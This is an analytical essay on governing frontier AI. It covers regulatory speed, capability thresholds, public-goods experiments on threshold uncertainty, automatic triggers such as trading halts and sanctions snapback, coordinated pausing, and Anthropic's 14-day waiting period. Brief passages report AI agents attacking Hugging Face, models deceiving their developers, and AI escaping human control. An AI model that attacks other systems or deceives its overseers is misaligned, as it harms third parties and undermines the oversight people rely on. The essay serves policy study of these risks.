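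Slow-moving problems support this view, because efforts to solve them also stalled even though governments had plenty of time to deliberate. In 1924 five workers died of poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made a lead additive for petrol, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes might harm the public. The additive hardly changed afterwards, yet the United States ended its use in cars only in 1996, after decades of resistance from the companies that made and sold it. Governments signed a convention on climate change in 1992, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

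California's Senate Bill 1047 provides a more direct test. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Legislators introduced it in February 2024 and passed it that August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out models by size regardless of how people used them. A year later, he signed a milder transparency law. The legislature had passed the stricter bill in under seven months, so its failure was not due to AI moving too fast for legislators.

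Fast decisions can also turn out well. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and five days later the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House rejected an amended bill on 29 September. On 3 October, Congress passed another bill that created new oversight bodies and gave the Treasury enough flexibility to buy shares in banks, which it soon did. The rescue remains unpopular, but it helped stop the panic, and two weeks of debate had improved the original proposal.

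Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines quickly while still requiring large trials. Companies ran stages of development in parallel, regulators read results as they arrived, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. By comparison, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives seven to eight years as the typical time for a drug to pass through the regulatory process.

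| Decision | Time taken | Powerful interests |
|---|---|---|
| End of leaded petrol in American cars | About 70 years from the first warnings | Mostly against |
| American bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days | Mostly in favour |
| First COVID-19 vaccine in Britain | Under 11 months | In favour |
| California's Senate Bill 1047 | Under 7 months to pass, then a veto | Mostly against |
| Delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules | About 8 months | Mostly in favour |
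| American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash | Manufacturer against |

Interests predict the outcomes in this table better than speed does, though half a dozen well-known cases can't settle the matter. The exception is the Boeing 737 MAX, which authorities around the world grounded against the manufacturer's wishes. By then two crashes had killed 346 people, and the authorities could already ground an aircraft without new legislation. Vaccine regulators also started with legal powers and established ways of testing a product. Europe's rules for high-risk AI provided legal powers, but most of the standards were still missing.

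The two explanations, speed and opposing interests, are hard to separate. Fast progress makes a lead more valuable, raises the leading companies' share prices, and makes governments more afraid of falling behind, so it can stall a decision by strengthening the interests against it. There is fairly little evidence that speed weakens deliberation when interests stay constant, but stronger evidence that fast progress makes AI harder to slow overall, through dependence on AI and the race between developers.

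### When visible speed prompts action

In June 2026 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He judged that early government actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. At METR's doubling times, AI time horizons grow between 4-fold and 17-fold in a year. The one-year lag is Amodei's impression, though, and he does not explain how he arrived at it.

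He uses Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic asked mainly for transparency in earlier years. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Measures such as transparency laws and export controls "felt like all that was possible". This explanation is only partly convincing, because California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024. After securing amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

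But the same essay contains an argument against the pacing problem. Amodei writes that within a few months the power and risks of AI had become undeniable, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that many policymakers had become more willing to act. People get used to a technology that changes slowly, because each year looks much like the one before, but when it changes fast, the officials who dismissed a danger may still be in office when it appears. Trump signed both a voluntary framework and the Accord within about four months of first refusing the framework.

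These responses were fast, but they were voluntary or easy for a president to reverse. In June Amodei called for mandatory tests by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas on regulation and economic disruption went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Visible progress seems to have sped up first responses without yet producing a binding limit. It can also push governments away from limits if they mainly notice how quickly a rival is catching up.

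Slow institutions can also hold new technology back. Amodei worries that AI will discover drugs faster than regulators can review them, leaving patients waiting for treatments that work. The effect of a slow decision depends on what the law allows in the meantime. A drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it, whereas a developer can usually release a new AI model unless a government stops it, so delay leaves the model in use. Amodei's proposal would change that for the most powerful models by requiring them to pass tests, as aircraft must.

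## Choosing a threshold

A law that requires tests of the most powerful models has to specify which models those are. That usually takes a threshold, and a usable one meets four conditions. Regulators can tell whether a model exceeds it before any harm occurs. Developers can't easily stay technically below it while creating the danger it was meant to prevent. Models above it are more dangerous than models below it. And everyone interprets it the same way, because otherwise a developer that sincerely thinks it is below the threshold will seem to be cheating to a rival that disagrees.

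None of the measures in use or under discussion meets all four:

| Measure | Present or proposed value | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act, 10²⁶ in US state laws | Developers know it roughly before training starts | The same computation buys more capability every year |
| Company revenue | $500 million a year in US state laws | Auditors already check it | It has little to do with danger |
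| Tested dangerous capability | Set by each company, for example help with making known biological weapons | It is closest to the risk | Results are often ambiguous |
| AI's part in AI research | Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress | It tracks recursive self-improvement | Nobody agrees how to measure it |
| Incidents | In California, for example, loss of control that causes death or injury | It needs no forecast | The harm has already happened |

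### Training computation

Training computation is the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer has to pay for the chips, so it can estimate the figure in advance, which could let a regulator act before the model exists. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives the developer extra duties. A US executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and other states adopted the same figure.

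Outsiders can't simply look up how much computation was used to train a model. Epoch AI found that several developers published too little to calculate it, so the group looked for models that scored at least as well as ones known to be above 10²⁵ operations, such as the original GPT-4, and estimated from there. A regulator with legal powers can demand the records, but rival companies and foreign governments would partly be inferring computation from capability, when computation was supposed to be the proxy for capability.

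A bigger problem is that the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. At the high estimate, that would happen in about seven months.

Developers can also add capability after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model becomes more capable if it reasons for longer, tries a problem many times, or uses tools and a memory. In one of its examples, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, with repeated attempts making up the difference. That model would be below both the European and the American thresholds, and none of the rules the paper examines imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses after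 training. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

All this suggests lowering the threshold over time, yet Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. The Commission can change the number by itself. It made a review one of its priorities for 2026 and postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated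 regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

The two camps want a compute threshold for different purposes, and a fixed one will fail at both within a few years. If a rule is meant to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading, its threshold must fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. A rule meant to slow the frontier needs a threshold that rises as developers buy more chips, or it will soon cover models far behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

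### Revenue and incidents

California puts its heaviest duties on developers that have passed 10²⁶ training operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue threshold is hard to game because few companies would turn away customers to stay below it, but it mainly measures who can afford to comply. Anthropic would have been exempt from these duties in 2023, when it already had one of the best models. A laboratory that relied on investors' money and used its best model only for its own research could stay exempt for years, even though a limit on recursive self-improvement would most need to cover that kind of developer.

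A threshold based on incidents leaves less to argue about, but it is crossed only after harm has occurred. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had to argue about whether AI agents could break into another company. The EU gained its powers to enforce the AI Act days later, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A threshold based on small incidents can still give warning of large ones, unless the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

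A threshold based on incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. California's law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developers. A threshold based on the number of reports would also discourage monitoring, because developers that monitor their agents closely will find more incidents than those that don't.

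### Tests that stop giving answers

Tests of dangerous capability ought to be the best measure because they come closest to the risk. But Anthropic, which relied on them for more than two years, said in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

Biology was the clearest case. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a model's risk is low. But passing a test about viruses is also weak evidence that a model could help someone make one. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

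A test that every new model passes can't distinguish between them, so developers have to keep writing harder ones. Developers also decide how many attempts and what tools a model gets. Fewer attempts or worse tools usually lower its score, and a company that would rather not cross a threshold has little reason to maximize that score. Companies also choose which risks to include. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why.

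AI's role in AI research is even harder to measure. Spending is one possible signal, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, spending would cross a threshold set at ten times today's level in a little over three months. Spending also measures effort rather than results, since agents can spend heavily on failed attempts.

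A threshold based on the share of research that AI does would be hard to apply, because that share hardly changes when the danger is growing fastest. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the working time and does that part almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as before. That limit is 2 times for a share of 50%, 10 times for 90% and 20 times for 95%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the limit, but a difference that small could easily be a measurement error.

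Measuring the speed directly avoids this problem, but the result is still uncertain. METR's calculation from Anthropic's August figures came to 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and no existing method is precise enough to distinguish the two.

### A game with poker chips

A vague threshold can also undermine cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten and weren't told that the game represented climate talks. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips, ten at 10 cents and ten more at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, everyone in it lost more money.

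The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, neither of which bound them. Then they bought their chips. Ten groups played each version of the game:

| Chips the group needed | Loss per student if it fell short | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average number bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Random, €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
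| Random, 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Random, 100 to 200 | Random, €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the threshold was random, a spinning wheel picked it after everyone had bought their chips. Only four of those 20 groups had bought enough to have any chance of reaching it, at best 20%, and all four missed. Talking first made little difference. Groups with a random threshold proposed higher targets than groups with a known one, but bought about half as many chips. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was random, roughly four in five bought fewer.

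### Why an unknown threshold is worse than unknown damage

The game is a stag hunt, so a student does best to buy their share of chips if the others have bought theirs. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 135. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and get 75 cents back, for a net cost of €5.25. If the student doesn't buy them, they lose €15. Buying is better even if the loss is random, because the smallest possible loss is €10.

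Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has already passed 100. One more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents, so buying leaves them 80 cents worse off. But all ten students gain the same 20 cents, so the group gets €2 of benefit for €1. Each student wants the others to buy but is better off not buying, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. No single chip decides the outcome any more, so each student can skip a few and tell themselves it probably won't matter.

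The range doesn't have to be zero for cooperation to work. If it is *R* chips wide, buying a chip reduces the expected loss by 15/*R* euros. With the 5 cents added, paying €1 for a chip is worthwhile when 15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1, or when *R* is at most about 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with narrower ranges around 150. With a range of 145 to 155 chips, four of ten groups were certain to avoid the loss and the other six had at least a 30% chance. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed, and the share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80% to 55%. Cooperation broke down at almost exactly the level of uncertainty the formula predicted.

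### Replications and a partly contrary result

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes another experiment in which every group succeeded with a known threshold and uncertainty generally did harm, which was worst when players didn't know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, however, cites one study in which groups did better when they knew the odds and another that found no significant difference.

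Real negotiators also meet more than once and may learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play ten rounds. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of groups raised enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120. Some groups got a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, which hardly helped, with 40% reaching $120. For others, the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, and 70% reached $120, although with ten groups in each version this improvement could have been chance.

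*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger experiment by the same researchers, with 750 people and less clear-cut results. All groups met a known target of 100 tokens, and 80% still reached 100 when the threshold was somewhere between 50 and 150. Uncertainty did little harm here, probably because the range was narrower than in earlier repeated games. But 36% of groups failed to meet a known target of 150 tokens, which was three-quarters of everything their members had. When the range was 100 to 200, 72% fell short of 150.

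Some groups in this experiment spent the first half of the game aiming for a target of around 100, then learned that the real threshold was near 150. They gave much more after the warning, but most still fell short, even when the warning was precise.

### From chips to frontier AI

In the game, players had to contribute at least a certain amount, while AI developers would have to keep capability below a certain level. The incentives are otherwise similar. Nobody knows at what level an AI system would escape human control or can give reliable odds. Each developer can reasonably think its own next model is unlikely to cross that threshold, but if they all reason this way, they may cross it together.

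Anthropic's experience fits this account. The company could not tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds, even with full access to them, and its rivals and foreign governments had far less evidence. Anthropic struggled to win them over because its case was unpersuasive, not because of their incentives, so its experience doesn't directly confirm the experiments, though the practical result was the same.

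The experiments may not carry over to AI companies. Students with €31 had less at stake than companies do, and they could not punish one another. The formula also depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, buying would have been worthwhile even with a range of 100 to 200. An AI catastrophe would be an enormous loss, so fear of it might restrain developers even if the threshold were very vague.

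But giving up a lead in AI is enormously expensive too, and people disagree about whether there is any danger to avoid. Not knowing the size of the damage did no harm in the experiment because everyone knew that the loss would exceed the cost of their own share. That condition doesn't hold for a developer that thinks the loss may well be zero.

Firms might race past a safety threshold even if they know where it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both know the highest safe level of capability, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the risk above that level is low, both firms race past it. If the risk is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, either can happen. Restraint is also harder to sustain if the firms can hide new models from each other for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger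 lead before its rival responds.

There may be no sharp threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger as a monthly chance of catastrophe that rises with capability. A 1% monthly chance, for example, adds up to about 11% over a year. On this view, people have to decide how much risk they will accept.

### Drawing a line anyway

Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but a limit of 50 lets drivers know what is allowed and lets the police identify who is speeding. An agreed limit on AI could do this too, even if nobody knew where the real danger began.

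A target could not by itself create the fear that made the students cooperate. They could have agreed on 200 chips, which would certainly have saved them, and about three in ten proposed that. But nothing happened to a student who ignored the target. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same weakness in the target of limiting global warming to 2°C, which governments endorsed in 2009 while pledging too little to meet it.

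A penalty can motivate people to contribute when fear of crossing the threshold doesn't. In the game with a range of 100 to 200, a student gained 80 cents by skipping an expensive chip that the group needed. A fine of more than 80 cents for each missing chip would have made it cheaper to contribute. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked roughly this way, making it costly for a country to stay out whatever it believed about the ozone layer. An arbitrary threshold can therefore stand in for an unknown one, but only if the penalty for crossing it is certain enough that developers fear it.

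The parties still have to choose the limit. Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 on some scale of capability. If the limit is 180, there is an 80% chance that a developer could reach the dangerous level while obeying the rule. The developer might also take the limit as official assurance that everything below it is safe. If the limit is 120, the chance falls to 20%, but the world gives up the benefits of many models that would have been harmless. The lower limit would also require more companies to comply and give regulators more models to check, and each year without an accident would strengthen the case for raising it.

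A limit set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. Officials could loosen the recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in, but tightening a limit after an irreversible catastrophe would be too late. That favours starting low, and so does the experience of the groups that learned halfway through that they needed 150 tokens. The main argument against starting low is that a strict limit that leaves out a serious rival may only change who reaches the danger first.

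Using several measures together would avoid some of the faults each has alone. Ansari considers training computation a useful first screen, but not a system of control on its own. A regulator could use a low computing threshold to decide which models need testing, then base any restriction on the test results. Models that the threshold missed would come under review after an incident.

When test results are ambiguous, the threshold can depend on whether the developer can rule the danger out, rather than on whether anyone has proved it. Anthropic did this with its biological threshold in 2025. Everyone could agree that the company was unsure, even if they could not have agreed on what the model was able to do. Such a rule would take effect early and often, since the most capable models already pass most of the quick tests. It was practical in 2025 because the safeguards were ready. If the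 rule had required a long pause, the company would have had a strong incentive to conclude that it could rule the danger out.

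## Automatic triggers

Under most rules, when a model crosses a threshold, officials must agree that the danger is real, choose a response and defend it against a company that wants to continue. The company continues while they argue. With an automatic trigger, the restraint takes effect without a further decision, and whoever wants to continue has to win the argument for doing so.

The default matters most when opinion is divided. Suppose ten governments need seven votes to decide anything. Restraint that requires a decision needs seven supporters, but restraint that takes effect automatically needs only four, because the other six governments can't lift it. When four, five or six governments support restraint, neither side has seven votes, so the default determines whether restraint applies.

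A trigger also makes officials explain why a risky project should continue, because they have to sign an exception to keep it going. Under an ordinary rule, they can let it continue without making a decision that others could criticise.

A trigger has four parts. The signal is the measurement or event that sets it off, including who reports it and how quickly. The consequence follows unless someone uses the override, and the restart is the condition that ends the restraint. Governments and markets have tried many combinations:

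| Trigger | Signal | Consequence | Override | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rules, 1991 | Capital falls to set ratios | Limits on growth, then a takeover | Regulators, with written reasons | The bank raises capital |
| US trading halts | Shares fall 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | 15 minutes' halt, or the rest of the day at 20% | Nobody in practice on the day | The clock |
| Chinese trading halts, 2016 | Shares fall 5% or 7% in a day | 15 minutes' halt, or the rest of the day at 7% | The regulator, by withdrawing the rule | The clock |
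| US deficit laws, 1985 and 2011 | Forecast deficit too high, or no deal on savings | Cuts across many programmes | Congress, by passing a new law | A new budget or law |
| EU deficit rules | Deficit above 3% of GDP | Demands for cuts, then fines | Finance ministers, by withholding their votes | The deficit falls |
| Iran sanctions, 2015 | A complaint by a party to the nuclear deal | UN sanctions return after 30 days | The Security Council, if no permanent member vetoes | A new resolution |

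### Banks and stock markets

In the 1980s US regulators often let insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many made riskier loans instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In December 1991 Congress took away some of the regulators' discretion. If a bank's capital (what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts) falls below set ratios, the bank must now limit its growth and submit a plan to raise more. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets, regulators have 90 days to take over the bank or record why another course would be better.

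The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks built up capital after the law passed, so the threat seems to have had some effect. But the trigger often came too late. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined bank failures since 2008. Every bank that had gone through the process because of falling capital and then failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

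The main fault was that the ratios use book values, which often fall only after a bank admits a loss, and a bank in trouble is slow to admit one. At the end of 2022, the bonds Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its books showed, and its entire equity was about $16 billion. It still counted as well capitalised, and so had not reached the first danger level, in March 2023, when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day and regulators closed it.

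Share prices are a much faster signal. American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987, and the current rules date from 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it stops for the day. As the pandemic spread, trading halted at the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On 16 March the index closed 12% down, its worst day since 1987, but it did not reach the 13% threshold.

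A review by exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The halts did not end the crash, which continued until the Federal Reserve announced huge new support on 23 March. But their purpose was to give people time to think, and 15 minutes was long enough to do that.

China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would stop it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index triggered both halts. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening and acknowledged that the limit had drawn prices towards it, which traders call a magnet effect.

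The difference lies partly in the spacing between the thresholds. Once American shares have fallen 7%, they must fall another six percentage points to trigger a second halt, which also lasts only 15 minutes. When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two points would stop investors from selling until the next day, so it made sense to sell at once, and everyone could see this. Chinese investors had other worries that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the rule probably did not start the fall, but it gave them a reason to sell quickly.

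### Deficits

The US deficit law of December 1985 set yearly targets for the federal deficit that fell to zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit too far above the year's target, the law required automatic spending cuts, half of them from defence. Congress let the first cuts take effect in March 1986. They came to $11.7 billion, 4% to 5% of the spending they affected.

Later cuts would have been much larger. In 1987 Congress raised the deficit targets and moved the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. By the autumn of 1990, obeying the law would have meant cutting the affected programmes by roughly a third, and Congress replaced it. The deficit that year was $221 billion, against an original target of $36 billion. The test had also been easy to manipulate because it used a forecast rather than the actual deficit. Governments could meet a target by making optimistic assumptions about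 the economy or moving a military payday into another year.

Congress tried again in August 2011. A committee of 12 legislators was supposed to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, and if it failed, cuts of that size would begin in 2013. Half would again come from defence, so that both parties would want a deal to avoid them. The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, then let them start on 1 March 2013.

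In April the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Congress passed a fix within a week, while less visible programmes waited for relief. Congress then loosened the spending limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The threat of cuts did not produce a deal, but the law did reduce spending for a few years. The part of the budget that Congress sets each year fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to $1.18 trillion in 2014, though lower war costs explain some of this.

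The European Union's deficit rules needed a vote at every step, although they looked automatic. A country with a deficit above 3% of GDP was to receive warnings, then demands, and finally a fine. By 2003 both Germany and France had broken the limit two years running, and the European Commission proposed moving them closer to a fine. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. On 25 November the finance ministers did not give the proposal the majority it needed and voted instead to put the procedure on hold.

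The EU's top court annulled the hold in July 2004, but it could not make ministers vote for the next step, and governments loosened the rules in 2005. After the debt crisis, they made fines harder to block. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission proposes for a euro country stands unless a large majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The first real test came in 2016, when the Commission proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. Because ministers could no longer easily block a fine, the political pressure had moved to the officials who decided whether to propose one.

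### Sanctions that return without a vote

The nuclear deal with Iran, signed in July 2015, lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions. The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. This mechanism, called the snapback, was set to expire on 18 October 2025.

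The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in August 2020. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a country that had left could not complain, and they ignored the attempt. Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, sent their own complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four votes out of fifteen. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

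The snapback worked legally, restoring sanctions ten years later against the wishes of two permanent members. It was less successful at restraining Iran, which began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and by 2025 was enriching uranium to 60%, against an agreed maximum of 3.67%. The European countries waited six years because using the snapback would probably destroy what was left of the deal, and they acted only when they were about to lose the power to use it. Such a rule can stop a veto from blocking sanctions but can't make a country that disagrees enforce them, and Russia and China declared the restored sanctions void.

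### Override, cost and the rush to the line

In most of these cases, who could override the trigger explains more about whether it held than how the rule was worded. Congress could lift its own cuts with an ordinary law, so they lasted only as long as Congress wanted them. Under the deficit rules, European ministers judged colleagues who would later judge them. The snapback held because every permanent member had to agree to lift it, including any that wanted the sanctions. A limit on AI would resemble the deficit rules if the companies or governments under it could agree among themselves to lift it.

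The size of a penalty also matters, and a larger one can deter less, because deterrence depends roughly on the size multiplied by how likely people think the penalty is. A penalty of 10 that people think is 90% likely deters as much as a certain loss of 9. A penalty of 100 that they think Congress has a 95% chance of canceling deters only as much as a certain loss of 5. In the United States, cuts of under 5% took effect in 1986, but cuts of about a third in 1990 did not. The snapback had the same problem for six years, because it offered no step between a complaint and the end of the deal.

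Whether an announced threshold causes a rush depends on what people lose by being late. American traders stood to lose 15 minutes of trading, while Chinese traders stood to lose the rest of the day. In AI, the design most likely to cause a rush would be a rule that froze every developer at its current level once any of them reached a certain capability. A developer that expected such a freeze in the spring would hurry to finish its largest training run over the winter, because it might be held at that level for months. A series of small steps, starting with a short one, would give it less reason to hurry.

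### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, published in September 2023 by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, is the fullest early design of a trigger for AI. Under this scheme, developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the model's training and release. Once other developers learn of the failure, they pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. The failed model's developer then contains it, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

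Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Anyone can read the published test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with penalties under a contract | The developers together |
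| Mutual auditor | One auditor that works for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is not really a trigger, because a developer continues unless it decides to stop. Other developers would probably also restart before the one with the dangerous model. A contract is stronger, but a developer can pay the penalty and continue, and a joint vote on when to restart may break competition law. With a mutual auditor, developers stay paused until the auditor lets them restart, so a disagreement keeps them paused.

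Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising because it seems close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They thought only ARC Evals could do the job in 2023. That group, now called METR, assesses Anthropic from the inside but cannot order it to stop. Alaga and Schuett also consider letting each developer choose its own auditor. This would make joining easier, but a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

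The scheme is severe because one failed test stops several companies. Suppose each of four developers runs a full set of tests every three months, and each set has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 19% each quarter (1 − 0.95⁴) and 56% over a year (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Companies that had stopped twice because of false alarms would soon want to leave the scheme. The proposal therefore calls for a very high threshold, while acknowledging that a missed danger could be disastrous, and leaves the exact level to later research. It also doesn't define which models count as "similar", and a company would surely argue that its own did not.

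One of their smaller suggestions is that developers plan other work for the chips that a pause would leave idle, and avoid promising customers a release date. A company that had prepared this way would lose less by stopping, and so would have less reason to fight the trigger.

### The 14-day wait

The waiting period that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is a much smaller trigger, but Anthropic has adopted it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and let a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially.

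During the 14-day wait, researchers can keep using the previous model for any purpose. They can also use the new one for safety and alignment work if they judge it safe for internal use, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The wait does not stop Anthropic from selling the new model, so a rival could in principle use it for AI research before Anthropic could. The proposed law would close that gap among the companies it covered, because it would bar all of them, not just the developer, from using the model for AI research during the wait.

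Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Two sets of estimates of how much the wait would slow progress, both from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, appeared within two days of his essay:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
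| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The two middle columns come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both use the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. He assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he calls generous. Even so, the estimated delay from the wait is much longer than that from Anthropic's delayed training run, which he expects to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more.

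In these estimates, a 60-day wait repeated with each new model delays superintelligence by 126 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide. That is about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, and at that ratio a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the ratio is already lower at 60 days than at 14 and would probably keep falling. This makes the AI Futures Project's own suggestion of nine months look less extreme.

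### Häggström's and Mowshowitz's criticisms

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes that Anthropic is six model generations from the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. The promise would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic. The modelled figure of 37 days suggests that he is right about at least the second, because progress would continue during the wait.

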